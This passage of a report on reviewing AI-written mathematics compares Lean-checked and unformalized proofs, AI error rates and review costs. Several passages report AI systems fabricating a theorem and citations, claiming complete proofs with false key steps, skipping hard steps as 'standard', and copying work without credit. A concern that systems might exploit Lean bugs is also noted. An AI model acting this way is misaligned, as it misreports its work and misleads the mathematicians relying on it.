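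The other, more substantial mismatch is in a bound on the effect of the pressure at a large distance *R*, which OpenAI uses near the end of the paper to show that two solutions of its equations must be the same. The written bound, equation (10.19), depends on the size of the difference between the two solutions' velocities, while the Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies. Bastounis and colleagues attribute this to a different method of proof. The paper relies on a published theorem about Riesz transforms, operators that recover pressure from velocity. The Lean proof uses a simpler version of that theorem together with a Sobolev inequality, which bounds a function by its derivatives. The two bounds are hard to compare, and neither simply replaces the other. The Lean version is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment and not just at almost every moment.

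Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they make no claim about whether the written proof is right. OpenAI's description of the code is accurate if read closely. The company wrote that the repository contains formalizations of the "results presented in" its papers, which leaves open whether the Lean proofs use the same arguments as the written ones. A mathematician can safely cite the main theorem, but anyone who wants to reuse Lemma 8.6 or equation (10.19) in another proof has to check it first, as with any unreviewed preprint.

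Bastounis and colleagues want such papers to go through the same peer review as any other. That is reasonable, but the stakes for a referee are lower, because a mistake in the written proof of a Lean-checked theorem means that the paper needs repair, while in an unformalized paper it may mean that the theorem is false. The August release apparently needed such a repair. According to *A Passed Proof*, a post for software developers, OpenAI revised the paper five days after publication and fixed a flaw that could have invalidated an argument in extreme cases. The revision lengthened the paper from 249 to 253 pages and did not change the Lean code.

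The three mathematicians also argue that no program can translate mathematical prose faithfully in every case, because resolving its ambiguities can be harder than the halting problem, the problem of predicting whether a program will ever stop. People can still compare an individual paper with its Lean file. When the three told GPT-6 Astra which bounds worried them, it described each mismatch in a little over three minutes. They still had to check its answers by hand, which they found delicate and very time-consuming. Until someone has made this comparison for a paper, its label should say that Lean has checked the theorem but that nobody has compared the written proof with the Lean proof.

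### Novelty, credit and readability

Lean would accept a proof copied line by line from another mathematician's paper. Lean had checked all ten of OpenAI's August results, and the complaints about them show how much human readers still have to check.

One dispute concerned an OpenAI paper that improved the best known limit on the density of sphere packings in very high dimensions. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said the proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator, and that OpenAI presented the argument as its own. He called this "research misconduct" and said the company was deliberately ignoring earlier work. The missing citation supports his complaint about credit, but it doesn't show whether the omission was deliberate.

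The complaint about non-sofic groups was mainly about the announcement. A group is sofic if simpler groups can approximate it in a particular way, and mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is. OpenAI's model constructed one that isn't. The key step in the construction combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the manuscript. He blamed the company's publicity, which had said there had been no progress on the main result for any of the ten problems in at least ten years. The two earlier papers showed otherwise. OpenAI later changed the wording and told Scientific American that it would also make small updates to the paper.

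The problem had already come up in May, when Melanie Matchett Wood, who later joined AGMAI, found that OpenAI's unit-distance result contained ideas very similar to those in earlier work, without credit. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, she said that it would be "professional malpractice" for a human who knew the earlier results to leave them out. It is hard to establish whether a language model drew on a particular paper or found the same idea independently. The earlier work deserves a citation either way, and a Lean file doesn't help a reviewer find it.

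The ten proofs also varied in readability, although all had the same Lean status. *A Passed Proof* reports that Fournier-Facio soon used the mechanism behind the non-sofic group to construct new objects. Henry Yuen had a harder time with the result on quantum parallel repetition, which concerns games in which two cooperating players share quantum particles but can't talk to each other. If they can't be certain of winning one round, their chance of winning many rounds at once should shrink quickly as the number of rounds grows. Yuen proved in 2016 that the chance shrinks at a polynomial rate, and OpenAI's model proved that it shrinks exponentially. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes Yuen as presuming that the proof was correct because of the Lean formalization. He thought he might need an afternoon to check the calculations, and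 wrote that even then he would not know why anyone would have thought of trying that approach.

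## How often results in each tier turn out to be wrong

Separating checked from unchecked results is worthwhile only if the unchecked ones are wrong much more often. Specialists expected to need months to read the October manuscripts, so for now the error rate has to be estimated from OpenAI's own corrections in the first few days and from tests in which experts graded AI-written proofs one by one.

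### OpenAI's withdrawals and repairs

On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts because of one sign error. All three were in the unformalized tier. According to Retraction Watch, one of them concerned Weil classes on abelian eightfolds. This is a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which is hard even to state in Lean. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted another 14 proofs that needed repairs.

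If Lean had checked about 300 of the original manuscripts, about 422 were unformalized, and the three withdrawals were 0.7% of those. Leech and colleagues don't say how many of the 14 repairs were in each tier. If all 14 were to unformalized papers, about 4% of the papers in that tier were corrected or withdrawn within four days. Some of the repairs may have been to Lean-checked papers, since OpenAI had already fixed a written argument in its August release without changing the Lean code.

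The count of three withdrawals also overstates the number of separate mistakes, because two of the papers were withdrawn only because they relied on the third. Four other manuscripts cite the paper on the zeros of the zeta function and could also be withdrawn if that paper is wrong, but this is much less likely because Lean has checked its result.

The low withdrawal rate is weak evidence of how many papers are wrong, because OpenAI can withdraw a paper only after somebody has read it closely enough to find the error. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 20% of the 422 manuscripts contain a fatal error, that specialists carefully read 5% of them in the first four days, and that they catch half of the errors in what they read. We would then expect about two withdrawals (422 × 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.5). If only 1% contained a fatal error and specialists read everything and missed nothing, we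 would expect about four. The real count of three is consistent with both cases, so it is only a lower bound on the number of wrong papers. The count will stay low longest for papers on obscure problems, because few people have any reason to read them.

### Seven hundred open Erdős problems

A better estimate needs experts to grade every answer, including those nobody would otherwise have read. Feng, Trinh and colleagues described such a study early in 2026, in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. In December 2025 they had run Aletheia, a mathematics agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini model, on 700 problems listed as open in an online database of Paul Erdős's questions. An AI verifier read the answers, which were in ordinary mathematical prose, and kept 212 that looked promising. Human experts then graded these, found 12 too ambiguous to classify, and reached a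 clear verdict on the other 200.

| Verdict | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not on the question Erdős intended | 50 | 25% |
| Correct on the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

The AI verifier rejected about 70% of the answers, and more than two-thirds of the rest were still wrong. This happens easily when very few answers are right to begin with. If 20 of 700 answers are right, and a verifier keeps 95% of the right ones and 25% of the wrong ones, it will pass 19 right answers and 170 wrong ones.

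Most of the 13 problems that Aletheia answered as intended already had solutions in the literature. The database had listed them as open because nobody had matched them to those solutions.

Much stronger models have since appeared, so the 68.5% can't be used to predict what a laboratory would release today. But the arithmetic still applies. If OpenAI's model failed on 3,700 of the roughly 4,000 problems behind the October release, and the company's screening let through only 3% of those failures, the release would contain about 110 wrong results.

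### First Proof's second batch

The Erdős study assessed the results that remained after an AI system had filtered its own work. First Proof's referees, who met at Harvard, graded everything the project's AI systems submitted. Nature described First Proof's second batch, in June 2026, as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

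*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AI systems on ten problems, contributed by mathematicians who had solved them but not published the solutions. Each proof was at most eight pages long. Several public models had already failed on all ten problems when given half an hour. The organizers then ran four systems themselves, with a limit of 24 hours and no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses, programs that call a public model many times and check its work.

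Thirty experts spent two days grading the answers, with two or three referees for each answer. The referees did not know which system had written which answer. They could grade a proof as essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. An error counted as minor if the referee judged that a mathematician in the field could be trusted to fix it without anyone reviewing the correction. A comprehensible and correct proof could not get a grade lower than "minor revisions", however poor its writing or citations, so a failing grade nearly always meant a serious mathematical problem.

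| System | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Princeton Momus | 1 | 0 | 9 |

ProofCouncil submitted nothing for one problem because its connection to OpenAI's model repeatedly failed. The organizers thought it would plausibly have earned a top grade on that problem, which explains why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* put the best system's score at "six or seven" out of ten. Technical faults also spoiled parts of the Momus run. Of the 39 submissions, 22 (56%) failed. Without Momus, 13 of 29 (45%) failed.

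Five of the 22 failed submissions were described somewhere in their own text as only partial solutions, so a laboratory could have held them back without an expert's help. Of the remaining 34 submissions, exactly half passed.

The other failures were harder to recognize. On a geometry problem, ChatGPT deduced the answer in a few lines from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem. The paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement to be proved. On a problem about random processes, ChatGPT claimed a complete proof but cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, meaning outside a set of measure zero. The mistake was serious because ChatGPT had called the stronger property the "key point", and the organizers noted that a non-expert would struggle to find it.

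Extra checking by the ProofCouncil harness reduced the number of failures. *ProofCouncil* (2026), written by the harness's developers, compares the harness's submissions on nine problems with answers from single queries to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, its main underlying model. Six of the harness's submissions passed, compared with four of the single-query answers.

### The October systems

First Proof repeated the test with newer systems in the first half of October. The third batch again had ten unpublished problems, this time with proofs of up to 12 pages. Thirty experts scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. A wrong answer could now receive a negative score, so submitting nothing was better than submitting a bad proof. First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil had solved nine of the ten problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven.

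*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the other results. MerLean, an academic harness, solved four problems. Siege, which Anthropic built on Claude Opus 5.5, solved three, and Humanize, which uses the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none. Scores ranged from −1 to 1, and 0.5 or higher counted as correct. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that this threshold allows small, easily corrected errors, so the seven and the nine include proofs that still needed repairs. It also warns against pooling the two batches into one success rate, because the problems and the scoring both changed.

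Siege took the most advantage of the new scoring rule, declining to answer five problems. This halved the amount that referees had to read, but two of the five answers it submitted still failed.

These results suggest that "unformalized" is too broad a label. The failure rate in October ranged from one in ten for ProofCouncil to ten in ten for Humanize. A reader who knows which system wrote a paper, and how much checking that system did, can make a much better guess about whether the proof is correct.

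GPT-6 Astra is probably the closest match for the October manuscripts, because First Proof also gave it one prompt per problem. If its 30% failure rate applied to the 419 unformalized manuscripts, about 126 would be seriously wrong. At ProofCouncil's rate, about 42 would be, which is still far more than three.

Neither is more than a rough guide. Ten problems is a small sample, and a system that fails on three of them could easily have a true failure rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. OpenAI used a newer, presumably better model and published results on fewer than a tenth of the problems it tried, so it may have weeded out many bad proofs. On the other hand, every First Proof problem was known to have a short solution. Some October manuscripts are many times longer, which leaves more room for mistakes, and nobody knew beforehand that those problems were within reach. A failure rate between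 10% and 30% is a reasonable working assumption for the unformalized tier until specialists have read a random sample of it.

A random sample matters because the papers that attract readers are unusual. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom cite Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". For their own benchmark, Bloom, who runs the Erdős database, chose 68 of its open problems in advance for their interest and difficulty. An AI system gets credit only for settling a problem in Lean. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra settled two (3%) and the four other systems settled none.

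That success rate is far lower than seven out of ten, but the problems were open and Bloom had picked hard ones. For a reviewer, the work of identifying failures matters more than the success rate. In the Aletheia study, experts had to read 137 wrong answers to find out that they were wrong. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a failed attempt produces no accepted Lean proof, so no mathematician has to read it.

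### Which errors a Lean check removes

In these studies, "wrong" covers several kinds of failure. A fatal error breaks the argument, and the theorem may be false. A repairable gap leaves out a step that an expert could supply, perhaps with a lot of work. Some answers prove a different theorem from the one requested. A rediscovery is correct but already known, which is a failure only if somebody presents it as new.

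| Type of error | Example | Does a Lean check remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal error | A First Proof answer relied on a lemma for which the referees found a counterexample | Yes, because Lean rejects any proof of a false lemma |
| Repairable gap | A First Proof answer cited a "fact" that is probably true but is not in the literature | Yes for the theorem, because someone has to fill the gap first; the written paper may keep it |
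| Answer to the wrong question | 50 of Aletheia's answers | Only if someone has made sure that the formal statement is the intended one |
| Rediscovery | Most of the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia answered as intended | No |

Repairable gaps can take a lot of work to fix. One referee in First Proof's second batch estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to rewrite a single answer about von Neumann algebras, even though its approach was right. Another answer, on matroids, relied on the unproved "fact" in the table. The referees argued over whether to reject it or ask for major revisions, and spent a long time looking for a proof themselves. When a result is formalized, the laboratory has to do this work, or pay for the computing that does it, before the result can enter the checked tier.

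Formalizing the proofs in Lean would have exposed most of the 22 failures in the second batch. An invented theorem, for example, would have needed its own proof or shown up as an assumption. But a few failures might have survived if the AI system had also written the formal statement, because Lean doesn't check whether the statement matches the original problem. The UCLA harness proved a weaker theorem than the one in the geometry problem. Momus invented a definition of "proper proximality", the property it was supposed to establish, and cited a paper that came out before anyone had defined the property in that setting.

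If somebody had formalized each question in the Erdős study exactly as Aletheia read it, Lean would have rejected all 137 wrong answers and accepted the other 63. But 50 of those 63, nearly four in five, would still not have answered the question Erdős intended. He posed many of his questions briefly, and a small omission can make a question trivial. The proportion should be much lower for famous problems, whose statements specialists have argued over for years, so a checked tier built from obscure problems would need more human attention to its statements.

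Lean also can't catch errors in the parts of a proof that are outside the Lean files. In November, Alpöge posted a heavily AI-assisted proof, with about 600,000 lines of Lean, that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down even without an outside force. OpenAI's September proof had used such a force. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reported in November that nobody had independently checked Alpöge's proof and that its numerical part was still unreleased. The result belongs in the unformalized tier until Lean has checked the whole argument.

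Lean can't detect rediscovered results or missing credit, so people have to check for them, and both are common even in correct proofs. In the second batch, three systems solved a problem about Möbius bands by adapting a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. ProofCouncil followed parts of the paper line by line and kept its terminology and letter labels, without citing it. All three solutions passed because the grades measured only correctness. Frontier systems have improved since then, but in October the referees judged only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions to have adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. These figures give readers of a single-prompt paper more reason to worry about its citations than about its main theorem.

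### Errors in human-written papers

How bad a 10% failure rate is depends partly on how often human mathematicians' preprints fail, and comparable figures are scarce. Journals record corrections and retractions, but only when somebody notices the error, and the same is true of OpenAI's withdrawals. Kempe's false proof of the four-colour conjecture would have counted as a success for eleven years, until its error was found. Leech and colleagues call 14 repairs normal for research at the frontier, which is plausible, but they give no comparable rate for human papers.

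First Proof had both human and AI-written proofs, but it assessed them differently, so the two groups can't be compared. Before the second batch, one expert refereed each contributor's own proof for clarity and correctness, and the contributors then revised some of the proofs. Only the AI-written proofs went through the blind, four-grade assessment. A future batch could mix human preprints in among the AI submissions, under the same animal names, with little extra work.

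Even if the two rates turned out to be similar, the errors would be in different places. A human author who is careful with the routine parts of a proof has usually been careful with the hard part too, and referees have learned to rely on this. In the second batch, however, the referees repeatedly found that AI systems wrote out the easy steps in detail and skipped the hardest one, sometimes saying that it followed from "standard arguments". A reviewer who finds no errors in a few sampled pages of such a paper has therefore learned very little about whether the theorem is true.

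## What it costs to review a result in each tier

Because a reviewer learns so little from sampling an AI-written proof, the only safe way to judge an unformalized paper is to read all of it, which is slow even when the readers are eager. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Andrew Wiles presented his first proof of the theorem in June 1993. Several mathematicians had been checking it intensively for two months when one of them asked a question that exposed a critical gap, and Wiles spent a year trying to fix it. In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude wrote a simplified version of the proof in Lean in 11 days, so anyone with a large enough computer can now confirm the theorem without reading the proof.

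### Which tasks a Lean check removes

A full review involves up to five tasks. A Lean check removes one of them and adds another.

| Task | Lean-checked result | Unformalized result |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the statement is the intended one | Needed, in Lean and in the paper | Needed, in the paper only |
| Compile the code and run the checkers | Needed, but mostly machine time | Nothing to compile |
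| Read the proof to find out whether the theorem is true | Not needed | Needed |
| Check novelty and credit | Needed | Needed |
| Understand the idea | Needed by anyone who wants to use it | Needed, but reading the proof does part of the work |

Reading the proof usually takes the longest, so skipping it saves a lot of time. But a reviewer who relies on Lean still has to learn the idea behind the proof, much of which they would have picked up by checking it line by line.

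Reviewing a partly formalized paper can require all five tasks. The Lean code for the October manuscript on Lech's conjecture covers only a corollary, so a reviewer has to compare the formal statement with the paper to discover the mismatch, and then still read the written proof.

### A cost model for the October release

A simple formula gives the expert hours needed to decide which results are correct:

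total hours = (checked results × hours per statement) + (unformalized results × hours per proof)

By OpenAI's count, its October release had 300 formalized results and 419 manuscripts without a formal proof of their main result. Suppose, for illustration, a specialist needs 4 hours to compare a formal statement with the paper and 80 hours, or two working weeks, to read a proof. Reviewing the formalized results would then take 300 × 4 = 1,200 hours, and reviewing the unformalized ones would take 419 × 80 = 33,520 hours. The unformalized tier has 58% of the manuscripts but would take 97% of the review time. The total of 34,720 hours is about 17 years of full-time work for one person.

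The results take far less time to produce than to review. OpenAI put the average at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result, so the 419 unformalized manuscripts would have taken about 1,257 hours. At these rates, each hour of computing creates about 27 hours of reading, though an hour of computing is very different from an hour of a specialist's time.

The total is sensitive to the inputs:

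| Assumption | Checked tier | Unformalized tier | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case: 4 hours per statement, 80 per proof | 1,200 | 33,520 | 34,720 |
| Only 252 results have their main theorem in Lean | 1,008 | 37,360 | 38,368 |
| Proofs take 12 hours | 1,200 | 5,028 | 6,228 |
| Statements take 56 hours | 16,800 | 33,520 | 50,320 |
| Lean has checked all 719 | 2,876 | 0 | 2,876 |

The figure of 252 is Xena's count minus the papers whose Lean code leaves out the main theorem. Compared with the starting case, it puts 48 more papers in the unformalized tier and adds 3,648 hours of review, or 76 for each paper. The two tiers would take the same time to review only if a specialist could read a proof in under three hours, which seems far too fast for research mathematics.

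The formula leaves out the time needed to check novelty and credit. At 5 hours per paper, this would add 3,595 hours, regardless of how many results Lean had verified. The formula also includes only one reader per paper, although many journals use two. The figure of 80 hours is probably too high for papers with easily spotted fatal errors, because the reader can stop after finding one.

### How long people take to read a proof

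Eighty hours is too high for short proofs. First Proof's 30 experts graded 39 answers in two days, or about 12 person-hours per answer if they worked eight-hour days. The 80-hour figure is far too low for the longest and hardest proofs.

Johannes Kepler conjectured in 1611 that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales, with help from his student Samuel Ferguson, completed a proof in 1998 that combined a few hundred pages of text with a large body of computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of twelve referees. After about four years they reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't certify all the calculations, and the journal published the proof in 2005. If each referee spent only 100 hours a year on it, the review took 4,800 hours, 60 times the figure in the model.

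Hales wanted certainty, so in 2003 he started a project to formalize the proof of the Kepler conjecture with older proof assistants. His team finished in August 2014. Formalization took nearly three times as long as refereeing, and a journal that required it would have delayed the paper by more than a decade.

AI systems have also begun to speed up reading. On 20 November, the day Levent Alpöge released his Riemann proof, Ravi Vakil posted a human-written draft by Alessandro Masullo that proposed a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Vakil (2026) wrote in *Hurried Announcement* that Brian Conrad of Stanford had been looking closely at the proof for months and that it was "so far looking good". The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the writing. Torres (2026) reports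 in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the draft had 940 pages, and that about eight hours after posting it Vakil added a note saying several people had told him of problems they had found with the help of various AI models.

This is one case, and the note leaves open whether the problems are fatal, but it suggests that finding errors may soon take less than 80 hours. If AI help cut the reading time to 20 hours per manuscript, the 419 unformalized manuscripts would take 8,380 hours, still seven times as long as the checked tier. The saving would also be uneven, because a reader can quickly verify a specific bad step that an AI model points out, but still doesn't know that the proof is right when the model finds nothing wrong.

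Until someone has finished reading an unformalized proof, people judge it partly by who has vouched for it. In the number theory blog *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Persiflage (2026) argued that Vakil shouldn't have posted the draft because he is president of the American Mathematical Society and was implicitly endorsing it. Alpöge's proof arrived the same day, and within a day people no longer had to rely on anyone's endorsement to judge it.

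### How long people take to judge a formal statement

According to Torres, Alpöge said that written versions of his proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. At an hour a page, a full-time reader would need about 125 years. The part a person has to judge is tiny by comparison. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, an interactive map of the code, identifies two files that contain the whole claim. One defines the new statements, and the other proves them, along with Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, by citing theorems from the remaining 175,185 files.

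Even these few lines need a specialist. Mathlib's experts had already vetted the statement about the zeta function, but the statements about Dirichlet L-functions were new. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. They concern zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. Some of these functions also have zeros with real part exactly 0, so the statements would be false without the word "strictly". A number theorist can work this out in much less than the four hours in the model, and the proof's length of 17 million lines doesn't add to that time.

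So in the checked tier, the time it takes to establish correctness depends on the length of the definitions that aren't already in Mathlib. The last column below is based on a reading speed of 100 lines an hour, which is also an illustrative number.

| Theorem | Lean code | Lines that a person has to judge | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines | 1 | Under 1 |
| Riemann hypothesis and its generalization | 17 million lines | Just over 20 | Under 1 |
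| Classification of finite simple groups | Over 250,000 lines imported by the statement's file | About 5,600 | 56 |
| Hodge conjecture | Statement only, no proof | Over 10,000 | Over 100 |

On these assumptions, judging a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture would take longer than reading a typical proof in the model. Statements are therefore quick to check mostly in fields that Mathlib covers well. However, mathematicians have to vet a definition only once. After experts had accepted Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, everyone who proved something about it, including Alpöge, could rely on their review. Reading one long proof saves much less time on the next.

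Intermediate results don't add to the reviewer's work either. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the final theorem uses 29,511 theorems, and the only line a human wrote was the statement of the goal. Claude agents usually checked each other's intermediate statements before trying to prove them, and caught several false ones early. A false statement could have wasted computing time, but it couldn't have made the final theorem wrong, because Lean wouldn't have accepted a proof of it. A mathematician who wants to reuse an intermediate theorem still has to read its statement.

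### What it costs to compile the code

Unlike the reviewer's time, machine time grows with the length of the proof. Mathlib is a convenient benchmark. Dvořák (2025) built it in 15 minutes on a fast desktop computer and in 6.5 hours on an older machine with 16 GB of memory. In *Better Mathlib build scaling on v4.19.0-rc2*, Limperg (2025) built it in just under 12 minutes with 96 processor cores. The build took slightly longer with 192 cores, so renting a bigger machine won't always make it faster.

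Anthropic lent Kevin Buzzard, who wrote the Xena post, a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory to compile its Fermat proof. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the code took nearly twenty times as long to compile as Mathlib on 96 cores. At the speed Limperg measured, that is a little under four hours, and probably more because Mathlib has grown since. Few mathematicians have such a machine, but most universities could provide one for an afternoon.

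Compiling can take much more computing than that, even for a result of little interest. On 13 November theHigherGeometer quoted a project that had used Lean to check the Riemann hypothesis for all zeros up to a height of 10⁸. The check took 240 million lines of code and more than 240,000 processor-hours on a supercomputer, or about 104 days on a 96-core machine. Nobody had doubted the result. A week later Alpöge released a proof covering every zero in about a fourteenth as many lines.

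Reviewers of that proof also found a way to avoid repeating the build. A program can convert compiled Lean code into an export, a file containing only the elementary steps that a kernel has to check. Sutherland posted one for the Riemann proof, which unpacks to about 62 GB. With about 100 GB of memory, other people could run comparator on it without compiling anything. The independent kernel nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another, con-leche, which Breitner had only just created (*Riemann con leche*, 2026), took just over three minutes on 64 threads.

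An export is both safer and faster to check than the original files. The Lean and Mathlib communities noted that checking an export can't run malicious code hidden in those files. They could finish their certificate within a day because experts had vetted the main statement in advance and nobody had to read the argument. The certificate didn't cover novelty or credit.

### When formalizing first saves effort

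So far, the model treats Lean proofs as if they were free. Suppose that formalizing a paper costs *f* hours, that it succeeds with probability *q*, and that someone has to read the written proof whenever it fails. With *s* hours per statement and *p* hours per proof, the expected cost of formalizing first is *f* + *qs* + (1 − *q*)*p*. This is less than *p*, the cost of just reading the proof, when

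*f* < *q*(*p* − *s*)

If the statement takes 4 hours to judge and the proof takes 80 hours to read, formalizing saves effort when it takes less than 76 hours and always succeeds. Some attempts are bound to fail, because nobody can formalize a proof of a false theorem. If four in five succeed, the limit falls to about 61 hours. At that success rate, the limit would be about 6 hours if a specialist could read the proof in 12 hours, or about 19 hours if the statement took 56 hours to judge.

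The limit on how long formalization can take and still be worthwhile rises with the number of people who would otherwise check the proof themselves. If five researchers each plan to build on a theorem and none would rely on the others' reading, formalization is worthwhile if it takes up to about 304 hours. So a laboratory that can't formalize everything should start with the results that the most people will want to use.

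Twenty years ago formalization almost never met this condition. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) quotes a 2005 estimate by Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a working week. At 40 hours a page, 61 hours would have been enough to formalize a page and a half. People got faster as the tools improved. According to *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*, a team led by Terence Tao formalized the main result of a 33-page research paper in three weeks, before he and his co-authors had submitted the paper.

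*The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* then guesses that a page of research takes 20 times as much work to formalize as a page of a textbook. On that basis, people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalize OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper. OpenAI did it with GPT-6 Astra in 17 hours, about a fifth of the 88 hours its agents had spent finding the proof. The post calls this a reduction in cost of four orders of magnitude, but it compares hours of human work with elapsed time, and many machines may have been running during those 17 hours. One commenter put the computing bill at $1 million or $2 million, which would pay for roughly 10,000 hours of a mathematician's time.

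The commenter gave no source for the figure. If it is right, formalization cost much more than having a specialist read the paper, which would take 1,660 hours at 10 hours a page. But formalization took almost no expert time, because AI agents did the work. Expert time matters more here, since few people can referee a proof about fluid singularities and no amount of money would buy 10,000 hours of their attention within a week.

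Easier theorems need far less computing. In three days, Anthropic's researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The theorem already has well-known proofs, so formalizing a new manuscript with gaps would probably take longer. The much larger Fermat project used about six billion output tokens, less than a twentieth of what OpenAI's agents used to find their Navier–Stokes proof.

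A laboratory may not know in advance whether a paper will fall within the limit. On the fifth morning of the Fermat project, the agents' shared plan still allowed one to three weeks to finish proving Mazur's theorem, a major ingredient of the Fermat proof. The agents finished it that evening. Earlier attempts at Fermat had failed because the agents lost track of what they had already done.

Buzzard told Anthropic that checking mathematics written by language models is typically "an extremely costly human-led process", and he expects automatic formalization to reduce referees' work. The model's estimates support this expectation for results that use familiar definitions. Formalizing the 419 unformalized manuscripts before review would save about 25,500 expert hours if four in five attempts succeeded, before subtracting the effort of formalization.

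### Understanding costs as much as before

Those savings come from not reading the proofs. If mathematicians eventually want to learn the ideas in all 300 checked results, at 80 hours each, they will spend 24,000 hours, about as many as they would have without Lean. With Lean, they can postpone reading each proof until they need its method.

The Riemann proof shows how far understanding can lag behind certainty. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a guide to the argument for the zeta function, written with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. The first version, on 21 November, had 164 pages, and the next day's had 265. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to one main inequality, and that inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. The theorem was already certain by then, so these gaps cast no doubt on it,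 but they show how much of the argument still lacked a human-readable account.

On 25 November someone posted a shorter Lean proof in lsernau's repository *grh-lean*. It has about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original length, and Rubinstein's computer checks confirmed it. At 100 lines an hour, a person would need 170,000 hours to read the original and 760 to read the short version. The true saving is probably smaller, because each line of a compressed proof can be harder to read. The shorter proof added little evidence that the result was correct, since the communities had certified the original four days earlier, but it may have made a full human reading feasible.

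Lean helped with this indirectly. Someone who shortens a written proof can easily introduce a mistake, so a specialist has to reread it. With a Lean proof, the kernel rejects any shortcut that doesn't work, so people and AI systems can keep simplifying it without creating more work for referees.

### Choosing problems whose answers a program can verify

For some problems, a program can check the answer without a Lean proof or a human reader. The research organization Epoch AI built its benchmark *FrontierMath: Open Problems* entirely from such problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that this way nobody has to read an AI-written proof after every attempt. A typical problem asks for a specific object that is very hard to find but easy to check, such as whole numbers that satisfy a certain equation. Each problem comes with its own checking program, called a verifier.

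Using a verifier moves the expert work to before the attempts. Epoch AI tests each model four times on every problem, so five models produce 20 attempts. Reading them all at 80 hours each would take 1,600 hours. If a mathematician needs 40 hours to write and test the verifier (an illustrative figure), that is less time than reading one attempt. Epoch AI describes the problems and verifiers as labor-intensive to produce, and paying mathematicians is its main cost. It tests the verifiers on variants of the problems with known solutions. A mathematician also confirms every successful answer before Epoch AI adds it to the headline count, but successes are rare enough for this to be manageable.

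Epoch AI decided against using Lean partly because some of Epoch's problems are hard to formalize today, and partly because it wanted to measure mathematical ability separately from skill at formalization. It was also concerned that AI systems might exploit obscure bugs in Lean. Passing Epoch's own verifiers doesn't always prove that a solution is correct. For example, when the problem is to find a fast way to factor large numbers, the verifier tests whether the program can factor particular numbers within a time limit. Passing would be strong evidence of a breakthrough, but it wouldn't prove that the method always works.

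Only a narrow range of problems can be checked with so little effort. Epoch AI acknowledges that its selection favours combinatorics and number theory and excludes many important questions. Often a program can confirm that a proposed object has the required properties, but not that no such object exists. Epoch AI guesses that between 10% and 40% of its problems have no solution of the kind it asks for, and it leaves any proof of that to mathematicians.

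A laboratory could still apply the idea to individual papers. If a manuscript disproves a conjecture with an explicit counterexample, the laboratory can publish a short program that checks it, and a reviewer can run the program in minutes even if nobody has formalized the paper. This wouldn't have helped with OpenAI's October result on the zeta function, because that theorem rules out zeros at every height and a program can only check up to a finite height.

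## How reviewers choose what to read

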